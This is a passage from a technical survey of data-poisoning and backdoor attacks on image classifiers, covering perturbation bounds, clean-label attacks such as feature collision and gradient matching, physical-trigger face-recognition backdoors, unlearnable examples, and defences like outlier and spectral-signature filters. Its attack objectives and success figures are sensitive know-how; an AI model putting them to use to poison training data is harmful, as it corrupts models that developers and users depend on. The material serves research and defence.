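| Every value by 2/255 | 0.008 | 0.43 | 3.0 |
| Every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| Every value by 16/255 | 0.063 | 3.48 | 24.3 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| A 7 by 7 patch from black to white | 1 | 12.1 | 12.1 |

The difference matters because small changes accumulate inside a model. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of pixel values, and the weights have equal magnitude and an L2 norm of 1. An attacker who shifts every value by 8/255 in the direction that raises the score adds 1.74 to it on the small image and 12.2 on the large one. Deep networks aren't simple weighted sums, so these figures only illustrate why a fixed L-infinity radius tends to give the attacker more influence over larger images.

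An L2 bound lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels. With a radius of 1.74, the attacker can turn one pixel from black to white. A radius of 12.2 allows the same change across a 7 by 7 patch, which is large enough for a visible trigger. Turner and colleagues used an L2 radius of 300 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is about 1.18 on a scale of 0 to 1. That is too small to change every value by 8/255, but it allows much larger changes to a few values.

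### Where 8/255 and 16/255 come from

Poisoning papers that give a reason for their perturbation bound usually appeal to precedent. Shafahi and colleagues chose 2 levels to match an earlier experiment by Koh and Liang. Huang and colleagues call 8 the "standard" additive bound and enforce it by projected gradient descent, a procedure from evasion research. The bound probably came from evasion research too, since Laidlaw and colleagues use 8/255 there for CIFAR-10.

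Evasion researchers also rely heavily on precedent. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu et al., 2019) surveyed 32 papers on evasion and found that 27 used pixel norms. Of those 27, half did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

The choice of radius can decide whether an attack appears to work. Dao and colleagues tried to make a face-recognition model mistake one person for another whenever the first wore sunglasses. They tested five pairs of people at two conventional radii, poisoning 5% of the photographs of the person to be impersonated. On four of the pairs, their strongest attack succeeded between 0% and 23% of the time at 8/255 and between 85% and 98% of the time at 16/255. On the fifth pair, it nearly always worked at either radius. Doubling the number of poisoned photographs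 at 8/255 helped less than doubling the radius, with success rates between 0% and 51% on the first four pairs. Testing only at 8/255 could therefore make a defence look unnecessary when it is essential at 16/255.

### Whether a small norm preserves the label

Norm bounds rest on the assumption that a small change to an image preserves its correct label and a large one may not. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight shift or rotation is almost invisible to people but can have a large norm. In an extreme case, moving an image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. On a 32 by 32 RGB image, the L2 norm of that change is about 55, which is 32 times the largest L2 norm possible under a per-pixel limit of 8/255, yet the image still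 shows the same stripes.

The assumption can also fail in the other direction, when a small-norm change alters the true class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on 100 handwritten digits. For each digit, they found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it as far as the bound allowed. They showed the results to 40 people and counted a change as successful when at least 70% of the viewers agreed on a new label. The changes succeeded for 21% of the digits at an L-infinity radius of 0.3 and for 37% at 0.4. When one of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand at a radius of 0.4, 88% of the changes succeeded. Under the L0 norm, successful changes altered a median of only 25 pixels.

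Those L-infinity radii are about ten times 8/255 or more, and digits are unusually easy to turn into one another. The evidence on photographs is thinner. Tramèr and colleagues show an edit with an L2 norm of 19 that replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, and random noise of the same norm that nobody would notice. For L-infinity, they cite a perturbation of 16/255 that made a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain, and a study in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. So a limit of 16/255 doesn't guarantee that the label stays correct, but the evidence against 8/255 is weaker. These researchers were searching for changes that alter the class, which an attacker without label control tries to avoid. Their results therefore show that labels can be wrong even when perturbations are bounded, but not that bounded poison is often mislabelled.

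Finding a better distance won't solve the problem completely. An ideal distance would place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could classify a new image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest labelled example.

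### What people notice

A change can preserve the label and still be visible, and several groups have tested visibility on people. Sen and colleagues asked participants to increase a change to a photograph step by step until they could just tell the result from the original. They used three animal photographs and ten patterns of change, and kept data from the 42 of 68 participants who passed attention checks.

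Two of the patterns altered the red values of 288 pixels in a picture of a cat. The median participant noticed the change at 62 levels when the pixels were scattered at random, and at 37 levels when they were around the cat's eyes. At any given strength, both patterns alter the same number of values by the same amount, so they have the same size under every pixel norm, and no pixel norm can predict both thresholds.

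Their data also show that a perturbation within 8/255 can be visible to someone who can flip back to the original. On a picture of a macaw, the median participant noticed a typical evasion perturbation when its L2 norm was about 1,049, but noticed a shift of every value towards mid-grey only at about 4,402. Spread over the picture's 268,203 values, these norms come to roughly 2 and 8.5 levels per value. On a picture of a panda, another evasion perturbation became noticeable at an average of about 4 levels. A person inspecting training data has no original for comparison and may miss changes that these participants noticed.

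Laidlaw and colleagues ran a larger test on a crowdsourcing site. Participants saw two images for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether they were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering L-infinity and L2 perturbations, recolouring, spatial distortion and other changes. Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different, which gives a rough rate of false alarms. The average LPIPS distance for each type and strength of change had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of participants who noticed the change. L2 distance correlated less strongly.

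This seems to conflict with Sen and colleagues, who rejected a neural-network representation and every pixel norm, though the L3 norm came closest to the human data. But Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether average distance rises with average visibility, while Sen and colleagues tested whether one threshold fits every pattern, which is a much harder test to pass. LPIPS may rank kinds of change well and still be wrong about a particular image. An attacker could exploit such errors, since *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible changes to an image often reverse the similarity results of these measures without changing human opinion.

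Poisoning papers seldom test their images on outside viewers. Shafahi and colleagues and Turner and colleagues relied on their own inspection. Dao and colleagues scored quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which depends only on the L2 norm and the number of values, so it misses the same differences in image quality that the norm misses.

### Why researchers still use norms

A norm bound has practical advantages over a perceptual one. Anyone with the original and altered images can check it by subtraction and get the same answer. An LPIPS bound depends on which network computes it. Laidlaw and colleagues found that AlexNet matched human judgements better than the newer ResNet-50, so a threshold set with one cannot simply be reused with the other. Norms also make proofs possible. An L-infinity bound amounts to two linear inequalities for each value, so Sosnin and colleagues could include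 it in an exact optimisation problem.

However, a proof covers only the set of changes that the norm defines. Tramèr and colleagues tested a digit classifier with a guarantee of at least 87% accuracy under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. The guarantee was correct, but it measured accuracy against the original labels. On the 50 hand-edited digits, most of which people read as different digits after the edits, the classifier agreed with the human labels only 12% of the time.

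Norm bounds also leave out changes that a real attacker could make. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an image classifier to resist L-infinity evasion attacks, and it kept 55.7% accuracy against them. Its accuracy was only 4.6% against spatial distortions that people noticed about as often. If the same holds for poisoning, success within a small norm ball is strong evidence that an attack is effective, because a real attacker has other options. A defence that holds within the ball may still fail against an attacker who rotates or recolours the images.

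### Physical objects as triggers

A pixel bound makes little sense when the trigger is a real object, because sunglasses worn in front of a camera change many pixels by large amounts, and the change varies with light, angle and distance. Earlier attacks with physical triggers, such as a yellow sticky note on a stop sign, used mislabelled training images.

Dao and colleagues bounded only the changes to the poisoned training images. These are correctly labelled photographs of the target person, altered within 8/255 or 16/255, and none contains the trigger. When the model is in use, the attacker wears the trigger object and alters nothing digitally. To test this attack, Dao and colleagues collected 21,238 photographs of ten volunteers, with seven kinds of trigger including hats, face masks and fake beards.

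How much of the face an object covered didn't predict how well it worked as a trigger. With perturbations of 8/255, a face mask worked 93.7% of the time for one pair of people but 58.5% for another. For the second pair, a smaller fake beard worked 97.8% of the time and a sticker 65.1%, though the sticker never worked for the first pair. Dao and colleagues suggest that a trigger works best when it hides the wearer's distinguishing features or resembles something already common in the target person's photographs, such as eyeglasses.

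To use such a trigger, the attacker needs an object that nobody will question and photographs of the person wearing it. Other people may also set off the backdoor by accident. In one test, the model classified 13.9% of photographs of other people in sunglasses as the target person. Dao and colleagues reduced this to 2.5% by changing the attack's objective to discourage such errors. The change barely helped with look-alike objects, and items that resembled the fake beard still activated the backdoor about half the time.

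## How small, correctly labelled changes alter a model

A perturbation that barely changes an image's appearance can move the image far in feature space, and the attacks below depend on this.

### Why a faint change can have a large effect

A network's features begin as weighted sums of pixel values, like the simple score in the last section. Shifting every value of a CIFAR-10-sized image by 8/255 in the most effective direction added 1.74 to that score. Shifting every value by 8/255 up or down at random typically changes it by only about 0.03, because most of the shifts cancel out. The two changes are equally faint, but the directed one has about 55 times the effect. Deep networks stack many layers of such sums, and an attacker can calculate which direction works best for the whole stack.

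Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, compared how random noise and optimised perturbations affect training. A network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images reached 94.6% accuracy. A network trained with random noise of up to 8/255 on every image reached 90.5%, while one trained with optimised perturbations under the same bound reached 6.3%, which is worse than guessing.

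### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues developed feature collision, a method that alters a base image to bring it closer to a target image in feature space. They tested it on a network that separates dogs from fish, aiming to bring the altered dog within 3 units of the target fish, the smallest distance between any two training images in that space.

The developer in this experiment keeps a ready-made network frozen and trains only its last layer, which divides feature space with a flat boundary. The poisoned dog image is close to the target fish image in that space but is labelled "dog". Training rotates the boundary by an average of 23 degrees to classify the dog image correctly, and the target usually ends up on the dog side too.

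Shafahi and colleagues' attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets they tried, using one poisoned image among 1,801 training images each time. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. An earlier method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. But the model's last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training images, so it could always fit the poisoned one.

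A single poisoned image failed when the developer retrained every layer. The early layers changed so that the altered frog's features were again close to those of other frogs, while the target aeroplane stayed with the aeroplanes. Shafahi and colleagues then used 50 poisoned images made from different base images, each blended with a faint copy of the target. The network often did not learn features that separated the target from all 50, and grouped the target with them instead. The attack made the network classify a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. The network was small and already trained, and its accuracy before the attack was only 74.5%.

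### Surrounding the target

Feature collision works best when the attacker knows the victim's network, because another network may place the poisoned image far from the target. Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, tried to make attacks work on unknown networks by surrounding the target with several poisoned points. Their convex polytope attack looks for images x₁ to xₖ and weights c₁ to cₖ that minimise

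*‖f(t) − (c₁f(x₁) + … + cₖf(xₖ))‖² / ‖f(t)‖²,*

where f gives an image's position in feature space and t is the target. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, and each image must stay within r of its base image.

The method relies on the flat boundary of a linear classifier. If the classifier gives several points the same label, it also gives that label to every point between them. For example, suppose three poisoned points lie at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) in feature space. A target at (1, 1) lies inside their triangle and is their weighted average, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Any linear classifier that labels all three poisoned points "dog" must also label the target "dog".

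The objective is satisfied even if the target lies on the edge of the triangle, where a slight difference between networks could leave it outside. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) therefore puts the target at the centre by making the weights equal, and reports success rates about 50% higher for some victim networks. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025), Xu, Zhang and colleagues needed only 100 seconds to run the attack, compared with more than an hour for convex polytope.

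### Matching the gradient

A developer who trains from scratch starts with random parameters, so the attacker has no fixed feature space to aim at. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) tested the earlier objectives in this setting. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with r = 16/255 and trained ResNet-18, a standard network. Feature collision succeeded 1.25% of the time and bullseye polytope 3.75%.

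*MetaPoison*, by Huang and colleagues, was the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks trained from scratch. It approximates the two-level problem by simulating a couple of training steps on the poisoned images, measuring the target's loss afterwards, and working backwards through those steps to find how each pixel should change. It averages over 24 networks to cover different stages of training. Geiping and colleagues estimated that the attack needed nearly 9,000 passes through the training data, and found that it succeeded 42.5% of the time on ResNet-18 under the same limits.

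Their own attack, gradient matching, avoids simulating any training. An attacker with label control could simply insert the target under the wrong label. Training on it would then move the parameters along a particular gradient, the direction that lowers the loss on that mislabelled image. Without label control, the attacker can perturb correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient points the same way. If u is the gradient for the mislabelled target and v is the summed gradient of the poisoned images under their true labels, the attack minimises

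*1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).*

The score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two gradients, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient of the loss on the mislabelled target is u = (3, 4), and the gradient of the loss on the altered training images is v = (4, 3). The score is then 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. A training step that subtracts 0.01v from the parameters lowers the loss on the mislabelled target by about 0.01 × 24 = 0.24, although the developer never trains on that image. The attack matches only the gradients' direction because their length varies greatly during training.

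Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, the target's loss under the wrong label keeps falling. The attacker cannot guarantee this alignment, because the attack optimises it for one trained network and the victim's parameters take many other values during training. In an experiment, the alignment still stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, but it turned negative on clean data.

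When the developer randomly cropped and flipped images, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 32.5%. It recovered to 91% when the attacker applied similar changes while optimising the perturbations. The attack could also use a publicly available network, so poisoning ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, took under four hours on a graphics card. Geiping and colleagues estimate that *MetaPoison* would take over 500 days.

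The table gives the main results for a single target. The convex polytope figure comes from *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020), which recreated the original setting.

| Attack | What the victim trains | Poisoning fraction | Bound | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | last layer | 0.06% (1 image) | distance penalty | 100% |
| Feature collision | all layers, already trained | 0.1% (50 images) | penalty, after a 30% blend | about 60% |
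| Convex polytope | last layer | 1% (5 images) | 25.5/255 | 88% |
| *MetaPoison* | all layers, from scratch | 1% (500 images) | 16/255 | 42.5% |
| Gradient matching | all layers, from scratch | 1% (500 images) | 16/255 | 90% |
| Gradient matching | all layers, from scratch | 1% (500 images) | 8/255 | 45% |
| Gradient matching, ImageNet | all layers, from scratch | 0.05% | 8/255 | 80% |

### More points or larger changes

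An attacker can often make up for a tighter perturbation bound by poisoning more images. In gradient matching, each poisoned image adds its gradient to the sum v, and the radius r limits how far the attacker can turn that gradient towards u. If halving r halves the useful part of each image's gradient, the attacker needs twice as many images to have the same effect on the parameters. With no bound, the best poisoned image would be a copy of the target, whose gradient matches at every stage of training, but an annotator would label it correctly.

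The success rate of gradient matching on ResNet-18 fell from 90% to 45% when the perturbation bound tightened from 16/255 to 8/255, although the first figure covers only 10 targets and the second covers 100. Xu, Zhang and colleagues varied the poisoning fraction. They attacked two groups of dog pictures: those that networks trained on clean data classify correctly throughout training, and those that these networks often misclassify.

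| Poisoning fraction | 1% | 0.75% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, consistently classified dogs | 96% | 96% | 74% | 59% | 26% |
| Success, often misclassified dogs | 99% | 100% | 96% | 95% | 66% |

Reducing the fraction of poisoned training data from 1% to 0.75% made almost no difference, so the attacker had more poisoned points than necessary. Below 0.75%, success depended heavily on the target. When Dao and colleagues tested face recognition, the attacker gained more from doubling the perturbation radius than from doubling the number of photographs. But this was a different kind of attack, so there is probably no fixed trade-off between the two that applies to all attacks.

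The poisoning fraction can also make an attack look smaller than it is. Gradient matching takes all its poisoned images from the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to the target. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so poisoning 0.05% of the dataset means altering about half of an average class. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, poisoning 1% of the dataset means altering a tenth of a class. An attacker who can modify only a few images of the chosen class could not carry out the ImageNet attack.

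Schwarzschild and colleagues varied the size of the dataset while keeping 1% of it poisoned. Success rates changed with no consistent trend, and whether feature collision or convex polytope succeeded more often depended on the dataset's size. Attacks tested on datasets of different sizes are therefore hard to compare, even at the same poisoning fraction.

### Perturbing the whole dataset

An attacker who can change every training image can do indiscriminate damage with very small perturbations. Researchers often present this as protection, because it could let people publish photographs that are useless for training. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, add "error-minimising" noise, which makes each image too easy to learn from. They look for the perturbations δ and parameters θ that together minimise

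*L(x + δ, y, θ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ r,*

averaged over the training images x and their true labels y. They alternate between training a network for a few steps and adjusting the noise to lower its loss. Training changes a model in response to its errors, so an image whose loss is already near zero teaches it very little.

Adding noise of up to 8/255 to every CIFAR-10 training image lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images from 94.8% to 19.9%. Using one noise pattern per class instead of one per image lowered it to 16.4%. A random pattern shared by every image in a class also reduced accuracy, but only if training continued long enough, so a developer who stopped early could avoid most of the damage.

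Fowl and colleagues perturbed training images to maximise the loss of a network already trained on clean data. In another version, they perturbed the images in each class towards a particular wrong class, so that the network would classify a hen as an ostrich, but kept the label "hen". A new model trained on these images learns to associate ostrich features with "hen" and then misclassifies clean images of hens. To test this explanation, Fowl and colleagues relabelled the images with the wrong classes that the original network assigned to them. Models trained on the relabelled images did almost as well as models trained on clean data.

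The hen-to-ostrich version cut ImageNet accuracy from 66.6% to 3.6% at 4/255, a change described as almost imperceptible, and to 1.5% at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the simpler version left ResNet-18 with 40.1% accuracy at 4/255 and 6.3% at 8/255.

The two groups disagree about error-maximising noise. Huang, Ma and colleagues found that it couldn't stop a network from learning when each image had its own pattern, whereas Fowl and colleagues found it much more damaging than error-minimising noise. Fowl and colleagues adjusted each image 250 times rather than 20 and also allowed for random cropping and flipping, which may explain the difference.

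To lower overall accuracy, these attacks must perturb nearly all the training data. When Huang, Ma and colleagues left 20% of CIFAR-10 clean, accuracy recovered to 86.9%, slightly above the 84.3% from training on the clean images alone. The perturbed images contributed little, but they didn't stop the model from learning from the clean ones. Perturbing all the images of one class still made the model fail on that class. In a face-recognition test, the researchers perturbed the photographs of 50 people out of more than 10,000. The model recognised clean photographs of those 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else.

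*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) found that the perturbations from the leading attacks of this kind are linearly separable, meaning that a linear classifier given only the perturbations could sort them by class. For example, if every "bird" perturbation slightly brightened the top left corner and every "frog" perturbation darkened it, one brightness threshold would separate them. The researchers then generated linearly separable perturbations directly. These were enough for a successful attack and required less than a tenth of the computation. Networks relied on the faint signal even though the photographs contained plenty of ordinary information about the class.

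Poisoned images can still be hard to pick out one by one, despite this simplicity. A developer sees the photograph and perturbation combined, and every other image in the class has a similar signal, so none of them need look unusual. Checking the whole dataset is more promising. A linear classifier normally does poorly on raw photographs, so one that fits the training images unusually well but fails on trusted clean images would be a warning sign. This check is an inference from the separability result, and it might miss perturbations that are separable by themselves but hard to separate once added to photographs. A collapse in accuracy on clean test images is a simpler warning sign.

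Adversarial training also weakens the signal by repeatedly perturbing the training images to raise the model's loss, which teaches the model not to depend on faint patterns. Huang, Ma and colleagues found that it restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) confirms this vulnerability and proposes noise designed to keep the loss low even during adversarial training.

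### The same attacks under common limits

Early studies of targeted attacks and backdoors used different networks, training methods and bounds, so their success rates weren't comparable. Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated four of the original experiments and then changed one condition at a time, with 100 trials for each. The four attacks were feature collision, convex polytope, Turner and colleagues' label-consistent backdoor, and the hidden-trigger backdoor, which moves poisoned images closer in feature space to images that contain a trigger. The attacks succeeded between 69% and 92% of the time in the recreated settings.

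Small changes to the experimental setup greatly reduced the attacks' success rates. When the victim used a common training algorithm and random cropping and flipping, the rate for feature collision fell from 92% to 51% and the rate for convex polytope fell from 88% to 19%. The rate for the hidden-trigger backdoor fell from 69% to 18% on a ResNet-18. Feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time when the target image was flipped left to right, so it would be unreliable against a physical object that a camera might capture from any angle. Some of the original "clean-label" images were also visibly distorted, including one of a cat that had become unrecognisable.

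Schwarzschild and colleagues then set a common benchmark, with a perturbation bound of 8/255 and randomly chosen targets and classes. On CIFAR-10, the attacker poisons 1% of the training images. In the "known network" column, the victim trains only the last layer of a network that the attacker has. In the "unknown network" column, the victim does the same with networks that the attacker hasn't seen.

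| Attack | CIFAR-10, known network | CIFAR-10, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | 32% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 0% |

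The bound partly explains the backdoors' poor performance, because it applies to the trigger in the training images as well as the other changes. Even the faint trigger of Turner and colleagues shifted pixels by 16 levels, twice what the benchmark allows. The backdoors' 1% result on the benchmark therefore doesn't contradict the original study, which gave the attacker more freedom.

The from-scratch figures for CIFAR-10 are averages over three architectures, and the attacker has only one of them. Gradient matching works much less well on an architecture the poisoned images weren't optimised for. In tests by Geiping and colleagues on the same benchmark, images optimised on one ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time on that architecture but only 8% on VGG11. Optimising them on six networks of three kinds raised the VGG11 figure to 35% and the average to 41%. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture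 can make up much of the difference with more computing.

### Easy and hard targets

Average success rates also hide large differences between targets. Shafahi and colleagues found that their attack on fully retrained networks succeeded on 70% of unusual aeroplanes but 53% of randomly chosen ones. In a September 2026 revision of their paper, Xu, Zhang and colleagues used gradient matching to poison 1% of CIFAR-10. They tried to get each of 100 aeroplane pictures misclassified as each of the nine other classes, and trained eight networks per attempt. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attempts succeeded on all eight networks and 17% succeeded on less than 40% of them.

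To predict which targets are difficult, researchers trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly during training. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on the aeroplanes most often classified correctly and 94% on those least often classified correctly. The network's confidence at the end of training predicted difficulty poorly. In one comparison, average confidence was at least 99.8% for two groups of aeroplanes, yet the attack succeeded on 47% of one group and 91% of the other.

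The 94% figure somewhat overstates the attacker's influence, because clean networks often misclassify those images too. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong class that Xu, Zhang and colleagues studied, the clean model already put the image in that class. Their measure works best at the extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplane images, its correlation with gradient matching's success was only −0.14, and on TinyImageNet it showed no consistent relationship. They attribute the TinyImageNet result to the small number of training images per class.

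These newer success rates are higher than the benchmark's, but the attacker also knew the clean data, the architecture and the training procedure. Gradient matching therefore remains a serious threat when the attacker has that knowledge, especially if misclassifying any one of several targets is enough. An attacker who needs one particular image misclassified may find it much harder.

### Choosing which images to poison

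A backdoor attacker can also make the attack more likely to succeed by choosing which images to poison. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who supplies the images for a single class and knows nothing about the other classes or the victim's network. Turner and colleagues perturbed images to make them hard to classify, so that the model would rely on the trigger. Nguyen and colleagues instead look for images that are already hard to classify and add only the trigger.

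They pass the class through a publicly available network and give each image x the score

*s(x) = (d(x, x₁) + … + d(x, xₖ)) / k,*

where x₁ to xₖ are its k nearest neighbours in the class, with k = 50, and d is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. The images with the highest scores look least like the rest of their class to the network. The attacker adds the trigger to those.

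Researchers poisoned 250 CIFAR-10 images, which is 5% of the target class and 0.5% of the dataset. When the trigger was a small patch, the success rate on ResNet-18 was 31% with randomly chosen images and 86% to 90% with images chosen by score, depending on the network that supplied the features. When the trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole image, choosing by score raised the success rate from 50% to between 76% and 82%. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

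The gains were much smaller on a dataset of German traffic signs, which look less like the photographs the public networks were trained on. With 5% of the class poisoned, as before, the patch succeeded 6% of the time with random selection and at most 10% with the scores. The wave pattern's success rate rose from 48% to at most 55%. Good selection therefore helps mainly when the trigger is already workable.

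The method keeps every label correct, but its changes aren't necessarily small, since the patch is visible. It also selects images that are far from their neighbours, a property many outlier filters use to flag images. In their main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues tested the attack against three defences that examine or repair a trained model, none of which removes unusual images before training.

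## What an outlier filter measures

Whether a filter removes a point depends on the outlier score, the threshold and the reference set. The reference set is the data the developer uses to set up the score, for example to calculate the average from which it measures distance. The same picture of a penguin may score high with a reference set of garden birds and low with one of Antarctic wildlife.

Turner and colleagues built a crude filter that used 1,024 clean images as its reference set. A developer may have no trusted data, so Koh and colleagues studied filters that use the whole training set, including the poison, as the reference. They set the threshold to remove the highest-scoring 5% of each class, so the filter removes 5% of the data even if nobody has tampered with it.

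### The case for filtering

The usual argument for data sanitisation, as Koh and colleagues present it, is:

1. Poisoned points that resemble clean data will hardly change the model.
2. So an attacker who wants to change the model must use points that look different.
3. Removing the points that look most different therefore protects the model.

Suppose again that the model is an average, this time of 1,000 clean points centred on zero. One poisoned point at 1,000 moves the average by about 1. If a filter removes everything more than 3 from the centre, the attacker's best option is to place points at 3. Thirty of them move the average by 90/1,030, or 0.087, which is less than a tenth of the shift caused by the single unfiltered point.

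The first premise is weak because harmful points need not be individually unusual. If some clean points also lie near 3, each of the thirty poisoned points looks ordinary, and the average moves only because all thirty are on the same side. Gradient matching similarly relies on many altered images that each move the parameters a little, with the small movements adding up. Koh and colleagues observe that anomaly detectors suit independent errors, such as random noise, whereas an attacker can coordinate the poisoned points.

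The argument also assumes that most of the reference set is clean. If the attacker adds 1,000 points at 3, the average moves to 1.5, which is as far from a clean point at zero as from a poisoned one.

An early study of sanitisation shows how much depends on this assumption. In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues cleaned the training data of intrusion detectors, programs that learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag everything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the detector learns to treat that attack as normal. They assumed that any one attack is a small share of the traffic and doesn't last long. They divided 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices, trained a small model on each slice, and had the 100 models vote on every packet in another 100 hours of traffic. They removed the packets that too many models classified as abnormal and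 trained the final detector on the rest.

Without this step, a detector called Anagram found none of the attack packets in later traffic to three servers. With it, Anagram found all of them and kept false alarms below 0.4% of packets. Cretu and colleagues then inserted one attack packet into every slice and into the data for the final detector, and the detection rate fell to between 29% and 38%. Every small model now classified the attack as normal, so the vote no longer removed it. They proposed that separate sites share their models of abnormal traffic, because an attacker would struggle to poison them all at once.

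### Five ways to score a point

Koh and colleagues tested five filters on data with two classes. In the formulas, x is the input, y is its label, μ is the average of the points with that label (the class centroid), and μ′ is the centroid of the other class.

- The centroid filter measures the distance from a point to the centroid of its class: *‖x − μ‖*.
- The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two centroids: *|(μ − μ′) · (x − μ)|*. It treats every other direction as irrelevant to telling the classes apart.
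- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and scores each point by its loss under that model: *L(x, y, θ)*.
- The SVD filter uses singular value decomposition, a method that finds the few directions that best reproduce the data. If the columns of V are those directions, the score is the length of the part of x that they fail to reproduce: *‖x − VVᵀx‖*.
- The k-NN filter measures the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training data, with k = 5.

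A small example shows how these scores differ. Suppose five clean points of class A lie on the horizontal axis at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and five of class B lie at 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5. The developer sets up each filter on these ten points, with k = 2 because there are so few. The loss filter uses an SVM, whose boundary falls at 2. Two new points labelled A then arrive, one at (0, 3), directly above the centre of class A, and the other at (2, 0), halfway between the classes.

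| Filter | Highest score of a clean point | Score of (0, 3) | Score of (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Slab | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Loss | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SVD | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| k-NN | 1 | 3.04 | 1 |

If the developer sets each threshold at the highest score among the clean points, only the centroid filter removes both new points. The SVD and k-NN filters remove (0, 3) but keep (2, 0), while the slab and loss filters remove (2, 0) but keep (0, 3).

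The SVD and k-NN formulas don't include the label, so changing the label on an ordinary photograph doesn't change its score. These two filters are therefore a poor defence against pure label flipping. Paudice and colleagues' method also uses nearest neighbours, but it compares their labels rather than their distances.

Some filters are also easier to distort with a few poisoned points. With k = 5, six copies of an outlying point each have five neighbours at distance zero, so the k-NN filter gives all six the lowest possible score. Koh and colleagues note that the SVD and loss filters are also vulnerable to such groups, because the fitted directions or model may adapt to them. The centroid and slab filters are more stable, since a few points in a large class barely move its average.

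### Typical points and correct points

An outlier filter calculates whether a training example's numbers are typical, whereas a person checks whether the example makes sense and has the right label, so the two can disagree. A spam classifier may represent an email only by how often each word occurs, and Koh and colleagues point out that a poisoned email can pass their outlier filters even if no grammatical sentence contains that combination of words. An outlier filter might also remove a correctly labelled photograph of a bird seen from below in fog, which an annotator would accept. The images chosen in *Wicked Oddities* are likewise correctly labelled but unusual.

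Filters therefore remove many harmless points, especially when poison is rare. Suppose 50 of 50,000 training points are poisoned and a filter discards the highest-scoring 5%. It removes 2,500 points, of which at least 2,450 are clean, so it discards at least 49 clean points for each poisoned one it catches. If it catches only half the poison, the figure rises to 99. Discarding just 50 points would avoid this loss only if every poisoned point scored higher than every clean one.

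An outlier filter removes unusual examples, which may be the only training examples of a rare bird or an odd camera angle. Filtering out 5% of the data can therefore do more harm than losing 5% at random, which would seldom matter much.

### Spectral signatures

Filters often work better on a network's features than on raw inputs. If a backdoor trigger is a single pixel, adding it hardly changes an image's distance from other images. But the pixel is an excellent clue to the attacker's label, so training amplifies its effect on the features. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this effect to find poisoned images in four steps:

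1. Train a network on the untrusted data and record the feature vector f(x) of every training image.
2. For each class, calculate the average feature vector m and the direction v in which the vectors vary most.
3. Give each image in the class the score *((f(x) − m) · v)²*.
4. Remove the highest-scoring images from each class, then train a new network from scratch on the rest. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images that the developer expects.

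The method works if v points from the clean images towards the poisoned ones. Suppose a share p of the class is poisoned, and the average poisoned vector is a distance d from the average clean one. The gap between the groups then adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance along the line between them. With p = 5% and d = 11, this adds about 5.7. If the variance within each group is at most 1 in every direction, the line between the groups is the main direction of variation by a wide margin.

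Tran and colleagues proved that the score separates the two groups whenever

*d² ≥ 6σ²/p,*

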